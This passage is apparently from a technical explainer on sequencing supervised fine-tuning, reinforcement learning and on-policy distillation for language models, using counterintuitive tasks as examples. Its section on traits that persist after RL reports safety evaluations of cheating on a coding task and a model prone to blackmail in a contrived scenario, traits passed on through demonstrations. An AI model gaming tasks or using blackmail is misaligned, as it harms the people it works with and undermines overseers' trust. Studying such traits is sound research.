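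PriFT would be a poor choice for a counterintuitive task because it preserves the starting model's existing predictions, which helps in mathematics but is harmful when training needs to change those predictions. If the starting model gives "drive" a probability of one in a million, the simpler version of the method multiplies that word's training signal by one millionth. The version in the table keeps a token only if that token and all others no more likely than it together have at least half of the starting model's probability. With "drive" at 10% and "walk" at 90%, it would leave "drive" out of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with little support in the starting model remain a problem for future work.

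### How much of the damage RL repairs

RL can sometimes restore abilities that a model lost because SFT ran too long. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, using the card game in which the face cards change value between training and testing. They tested an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller Qwen model at many points during SFT, and started separate RL runs from different points.

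The models learned the answer format early, and their accuracy under the changed rule peaked soon afterwards. It then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. An earlier version of the study, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, gives the figures under the changed rule:

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
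| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

RL recovered about three-quarters of the performance Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model surpassed its own best point during SFT. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores an ability here rather than creating one. The comparison somewhat favors SFT, because they chose the best point using the changed-rule results. A developer who doesn't know how the rules will change could not do that, and could not use the loss on ordinary test questions either, because it kept improving after the peak.

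Part of the repair may come from RL rewarding correct solutions that SFT makes less probable. With the cards 1, 2, 3 and 4, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 equal 24. If the demonstration contains only one of them, SFT makes the other less probable. In RL, a program checks the result and rewards both. Switching to RL can therefore stop training from penalising valid ways of solving the problem, some of which may be useful under the new rule.

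For Llama, RL improved accuracy under the changed rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200 of SFT, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the problems under the training rule. RL did not help before that range because the model had too few right answers, or after it because the model had too few wrong ones. Jin and colleagues also link excessive SFT to a loss of variety in the answers. Chu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a navigation task with images. After very long SFT, the model kept following the training rule and got fewer than 1% of steps right under the changed rule, and RL did not help it recover.

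Misra and colleagues' models recovered from much lower accuracy, so 40% is not a general minimum. Their RL also rewarded the damaged skill directly, whereas RL in the card game rewarded answers only under the old rule, and any improvement under the new rule was a side effect.

### When to switch

The best time to stop SFT depends on the model and the data, so a fixed number of passes over the demonstrations is a poor rule. For ordinary mathematics, Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any candidate model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. To predict actual scores after RL, a developer can run RL from a few candidates and use the results to estimate scores for the others.

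This needs some changes for counterintuitive tasks. An average score can hide complete failure on the questions that matter. The hidden rule applied to 36 of Sarı's 160 test applications, so a model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score 78%. Pass@64 is also a poor guide when there are only four possible decisions, because it can be high even if the model is rarely right. A model that chose manual review for a former Google employee 5% of the time would have a pass@64 of 96% on that application, although only a third of its groups of eight would contain a right answer.

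A better measure is the share of groups with both right and wrong answers, counted separately for the counterintuitive questions. If it is close to zero because nearly all the answers are wrong, the model needs more or better demonstrations. Once most groups are mixed, RL can reinforce the right answers over the wrong ones. Further SFT may be worthwhile if good demonstrations are available, since the model learns rare answers faster from SFT than from RL, but it needs a check against overtraining, such as questions under changed rules. For the lender, these might include founders from other technology companies, or a prompt that explicitly suspends the policy on former Google employees. If accuracy on these starts to fall while the ordinary score rises, SFT has probably gone on too long.

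### Traits that remain after RL

RL made the quality of the demonstrations almost irrelevant to the final scores in Misra and colleagues' experiment. A 2026 finding from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team seems to suggest the opposite. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text, trained them by SFT on Google's usual mixture of demonstrations, and compared them with the finished products, which had also gone through later stages such as RL.

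The tests measured how the models handled ethical dilemmas, whether they refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, and whether they cheated when asked to speed up a program. Another comparison used 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only models and the finished ones behaved very similarly across these tests. The team had not expected this and concluded that most safety-relevant traits of the two models come from pretraining and SFT. It cautions that other model families and future versions of Gemini may differ.

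The two results may be compatible if RL changes the behaviour that the reward measures and leaves much of the model's other behaviour alone. Misra and colleagues rewarded correct final answers, and the damage to final-answer accuracy disappeared. Most of the rewards used for Gemini probably depended little on how the model behaved in ethical dilemmas, so whatever SFT had taught would remain. This explanation also fits RL's tendency to keep a model close to its starting point.

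This explanation does not easily account for some of the Gemini tests. Developers often use RL specifically to discourage harmful answers, and programming tasks can accidentally reward cheating, so RL might have been expected to change those traits. They may have stayed the same because the demonstrations already reflected earlier RL. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another project, using answers from different models. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash often doubted that the year was 2026 and was prone to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These traits largely disappeared when other companies' models answered the same prompts. SFT can pass on traits that the demonstrating model acquired through RL, and a later RL stage may then have little left to change. The comparison therefore does not show that RL in general has little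 influence on safety.

The card game challenges the hypothesis more directly, because RL under the old rule also improved accuracy under the new one, which the reward never measured. Shi and colleagues found a harmful side effect of the same kind, with RL on solvable problems making models less likely to report that other problems had no answer. A change can evidently spread to behaviour that depends on the same skill or habit. A weaker hypothesis is more plausible, that RL changes whatever affects the reward on the training questions, along with closely related behaviour, while other traits mostly persist.

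Even this version goes beyond what either study tested. Misra and colleagues measured only mathematics, and Google DeepMind did not compare traits that the reward covered with traits that it didn't. An experiment based on the lending example could test the hypothesis. The demonstrations would lead the model to the looser rule about technology companies, and every one would end with an offer to telephone the applicant. RL would then score only the decision, on applications that include founders from Microsoft. If the hypothesis is right, the looser rule should fade while the model keeps offering to telephone applicants.

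Demonstrations would also need the most care in behavior that the reward cannot measure. A wrong sum may do little harm if RL later scores the sums, but a habit that never affects the score has to be fixed before RL starts. Deleting the demonstrations that show it may not be enough. In the Google DeepMind follow-up, removing the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned a date hardly reduced the model's confusion about the year, while replacing just those answers with ones from other models eliminated it.

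## Feeding correct answers into reinforcement learning without a separate first stage

A developer can use demonstrations during RL, not just before it, by putting them in the prompt as worked examples or using them alongside the rewards in each update. A stronger model can also grade the trained model's answers token by token. Other methods add no answers but push the model to vary its attempts or learn from its failures. All of these methods address a limitation of GRPO, which gives the model nothing to learn from when every sampled answer is wrong. For a counterintuitive task, it matters a lot whether the right answer comes from outside or the model still has to find it.

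### Worked examples that disappear

A model that almost never answers a question correctly may do better after reading a few solved ones. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) used this to get RL started. They made a small bank of solved problems for each task and, at the start of training, put two of them before about half the questions. They steadily lowered this share to zero, so the model finished training on questions without examples. The reward and the loss stayed the same, and the only extra work was making the bank and processing longer prompts.

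On five kinds of puzzle and two models with 3 billion weights, the examples improved on plain GRPO in all ten cases, by between 1.3 and 22.3 points. A test on Q, a programming language for financial databases, is closer to a counterintuitive task. Q evaluates expressions from right to left, so 2*3+4 equals 14, where most languages give 10. After plain GRPO, 89.1% of the model's programs were valid Q, but only 5.0% passed all their tests. With examples during training, 80.9% were valid and 26.3% passed. Examples in the prompt without any training raised the success rate to only 0.4%, so most of the improvement came from RL once it had something to reinforce. However, the model had already been trained on a good deal of Q, and the reward gave partial credit.

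With RLOO, another RL algorithm, examples raised scores on three puzzles by 26 to 47 points but lowered the score on matrix puzzles from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples have to suit the task.

RL with an example in the prompt makes the right answer more probable after that example, and any gain on the question without the example has to carry over through shared weights. In the lending task, a model could earn its reward by matching a new applicant to a similar one in the example, and might then go back to rejecting former Google employees once the examples were gone. The gains on Q and the puzzles lasted, but those tasks require a general skill, which probably carries over more easily than an arbitrary fact.

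### Hints and forced variety

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used hints of only a few words, such as "Pythagorean theorem". GPT-4o mini wrote two hints for each mathematics problem without having to solve it. The model being trained was given one of them for about half its answers and no hint for the rest.

They also added a loss term to carry the gains over to the question without a hint. When the model finds a good answer with a hint, this term raises the probability of the same answer without the hint, in proportion to its advantage. Suppose a hint to consider what the errand requires raises the probability of "drive" from 0.1% to 20%. The model then needs five samples on average to find a right answer, instead of 1,000. That answer works much like a demonstration for the question without the hint. Because the model sampled it with the hint, the 0.1%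 probability no longer limits the update.

With hints and eight answers per question, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests. GRPO reached 45.4% with eight answers and 48.7% with 32. The hinted version used about a third of the computing power of the 32-answer run, even though its extra term increases training computation by roughly 44% for the same number of answers. Random hints worked better than those ranked most useful, so variety seems to have mattered more than the hints' content.

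*EEPO* (2025) gets varied answers without hints. The model samples half its answers, a temporary update makes those answers less likely, and the altered model samples the other half. RL then trains the original model on all of them. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.1% on four mathematics tests, compared with 21.0% with GRPO. Suppressing "walk" on the car wash question would leave "drive" as the only alternative, but when a question has thousands of possible answers, suppressing one wrong answer would mostly lead to other wrong ones.

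### Demonstrations and rewards in the same update

The simplest kind of joint training takes a weighted average of the two gradients:

update = (1 − λ) × SFT gradient + λ × RL gradient

In the two-answer car wash case with equal weights, SFT contributes a push of (1 − p)/2 towards "drive" and plain RL contributes p(1 − p)/2. When "drive" has a probability of 0.1%, the demonstration provides 99.9% of the push, and at 50% it still provides two-thirds. Training shifts gradually from SFT towards RL without anyone choosing when to switch. But the demonstration keeps pulling the model towards one wording even after the model has found other good answers.

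Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, first released in September 2025, compared this mixture with RL alone, SFT followed by RL, and their own cooperative method, BRIDGE. BRIDGE adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model. A copy of the model trains by RL alone as a point of comparison. The adapter learns to imitate the demonstrations and also to increase the jointly trained model's lead in reward over that copy. Demonstrations should then have most influence where they help RL. These are the averages over five mathematics tests:

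| Starting model | RL alone | SFT, then RL | Simple mixture | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2% | 32.2% | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.8% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.9% | 45.5% | 40.1% | 49.9% |

The simple mixture did worse than RL alone on all three models, so adding demonstrations could hurt performance. BRIDGE did best on all three. It also took less time than the two-stage method, 6.9 hours against 12.3 on the smallest Qwen model and 33.5 against 39.1 on the largest, but needed more memory. However, most of its average lead over the two-stage method on Qwen3-8B-Base, 3.5 of 4.4 points, comes from a single 40-problem test, on which BRIDGE solved 28 problems and the two-stage method 21.

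A later comparison favoured SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious one discarded the gradients from all but the first part of each batch, which weakened the SFT baselines in several papers on joint training but did not affect the joint methods. Fixing both bugs raised the average SFT score from 48.3% to 54.0%.

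They then compared the corrected sequence with five published joint methods:

- LUFFY adds a demonstration to each group of sampled answers, so the group contains a right answer even if the model's own are all wrong.
- ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT on the problems the model fails.
- SRFT combines both losses in every batch and adjusts their weights during training.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and lets it write the rest.
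- HPT uses SFT when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, and GRPO otherwise.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, while the best joint method, SRFT, averaged 53.2%. With only 50 RL steps, SFT followed by RL still averaged 55.6% and used a little over half as much computing power as LUFFY. SRFT had a small lead on three tests outside mathematics.

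The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which was already weak at mathematics. The two-stage method averaged 43.7% and the best joint method 21.5%. After SFT, the model started RL with a training reward of about 60%, whereas its reward never rose above 30% with LUFFY or ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues argue that joint training has to teach a skill and refine it at the same time, while the model's own answers receive almost no reward. For three of the five methods they used published scores, which for Llama came from a different prompt format, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points.

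They did not test BRIDGE, and the more serious bug would not have affected it, because Chen and colleagues used other software. But BRIDGE's two-stage baseline may have been weak for another reason. Chen and colleagues report one learning rate for all their training, and if they also used it for SFT, the SFT rate was a hundredth of that in the corrected sequence. Limozin and colleagues found that one set of SFT settings, including a tenfold lower rate, lowered the score by 5.5 points. So on ordinary mathematics there is no good evidence yet that joint training beats well-run SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On a counterintuitive task, both methods could use the same demonstrations, and the Llama result suggests that a model with little initial success should learn from them first.

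### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, generates an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates the probability of each token given everything before it. The student's reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Scoring an answer takes the teacher much less computing time than generating one, and the answer doesn't have to be complete.

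Suppose the teacher gives "drive" a probability of 95%, the student gives it 10%, and all eight sampled answers are "walk". GRPO compares the answers with each other, so each gets an advantage of zero. Comparing the teacher's probability for "walk" with the student's instead gives each answer a reward of ln(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9, so training makes "walk" less probable.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher model, which could solve it, gave its largest penalties to the words that began each line of mistaken reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from what the student had already written.

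The method can also take less compute than RL. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, in which 17,920 GPU hours of RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%, while 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4%. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher's grades often offer little correction after an early mistake, because the teacher predicts much the same continuation as the student. Cutting answers short at that point removed 60% of the text and raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%.

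Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained only on problems that the student solved at most three-quarters of the time. Scores fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. The size of the fall is uncertain, since one configuration lost 6.7, 20.0 and 0 points in three runs on a 30-problem test. The same software improved a weaker student by 4.6 points on easier problems, so it was not simply broken. Car wash answers are too short to have this problem, but long reasoning on a counterintuitive question could easily go wrong in its first sentence.

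The success of on-policy distillation also depends on the choice of teacher. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, found that students closed only 13% to 48% of the accuracy gap to larger teachers, but 71% and 77% of the gap to two teachers made by training the student further with RL. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must offer the student something new.

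### When the student never gives the teacher's answer

On-policy distillation gives a signal even when every sampled answer is wrong, but the signal can be extremely weak. In the two-answer case, the average push is p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-odds. If the student's probability of answering "drive" is one in a million and the teacher's is 95%, the difference is about 17. The student then takes more than 60,000 units of time to reach 50%, compared with a million for plain RL and 15 for SFT.

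*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers, a mistake the students almost never made. After 42 updates of ordinary on-policy distillation, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 points. Another version draws a token from the teacher at each point in the student's answer and trains the student to predict it. Its push depends on the difference between the two models' probabilities, without the factor p, and it raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points.

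To check the cause, they gave the ordinary method the larger update at the point where the list could end and changed nothing else. The students then learned the mistake. The starting rate also mattered. A Qwen3 student that initially made the mistake in 0.11% of its answers learned it within 42 updates, but one that made it in 0.05% did not. With five times as many updates, three of eight students that had started without the mistake also learned it.

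If a student almost never sends a former Google employee to manual review, ordinary on-policy distillation will probably be slow to teach it to do so, even if the teacher knows the rule. The version that uses the teacher's tokens should be much faster, because it works more like SFT at the points the student reaches.

A teacher that shares the student's wrong assumption makes the student worse. If the teacher gives "drive" a probability of 5% and the student gives it 10%, each answer of "drive" receives a reward of −0.7, and training moves the student towards 5%. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) notes that the basic method never checks whether the teacher is right. It therefore uses a program to test the teacher's answers to each question, and falls back on GRPO where the teacher is unreliable. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, also use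 a program to decide when to trust the teacher, and improved on the basic method by 2.9 points with short answers. Such checks prevent a bad teacher from doing harm, but they can't supply an answer that neither model ever gives.

### Learning from reflections on failure

A failed attempt at a programming task can still contain useful evidence, such as an error message. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B attempt a task, review the record and any test feedback, and explain what had gone right or wrong. They then used SFT to train the model on the explanation alone. This training did not directly change the probability of any recorded action, and the prompts for later attempts did not include the explanations.

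On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, training with reflections raised the model's score from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates, six fewer problems solved. On the same hardware, 40 updates took 4.3 hours with reflections and 8.3 hours with GRPO. Learning to explain also seems to have affected how the model acted, since after ten updates 32% of the correct steps in old attempts had become more probable, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones.

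Light and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on single tasks that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. But as with the problems in *MATH-Beyond*, the starting model may already have been able to solve both tasks occasionally. Even if it had the same success rates before training, it would have failed all 64 attempts 32% of the time on the first task and 12% of the time on the second. A third task gives better evidence that the method works, because success rose from 2 in 64 attempts to about 12%, but the model had already solved that task before training.

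### Which methods could teach the lending rule?

General knowledge doesn't reveal the lender's hidden rule, so that information has to come from outside:

| Method | What comes from outside, besides any reward | Could it teach the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Solved applications | Yes, if the lesson carries over to bare prompts |
| Short hints | A few words | Only if a hint points to manual review or the founder's former employer |
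| Suppressing common answers | Nothing | Only by trial and error |
| Joint training | Demonstrations | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities | Yes, if the teacher knows the rule, but slowly in its usual form |
| Reflections | Feedback on each attempt | Only if the feedback reveals the decision |

Trial and error is promising here because there are only four decisions. If the model had to try all of them on a founder from Google, the reward would show that manual review was right. This would not work if the rule required an arbitrary eight-digit code, because the model would have to guess from 100 million possibilities.

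The car wash question is different because most models presumably know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but they don't use that fact when they answer. A hint or more varied attempts may be enough to get a model to use it, and rewarding correct answers could then make it do so reliably. None of these experiments used a task designed so that the model's usual answer was wrong, so we can only infer from each method's mechanism how well it would work on such a task.
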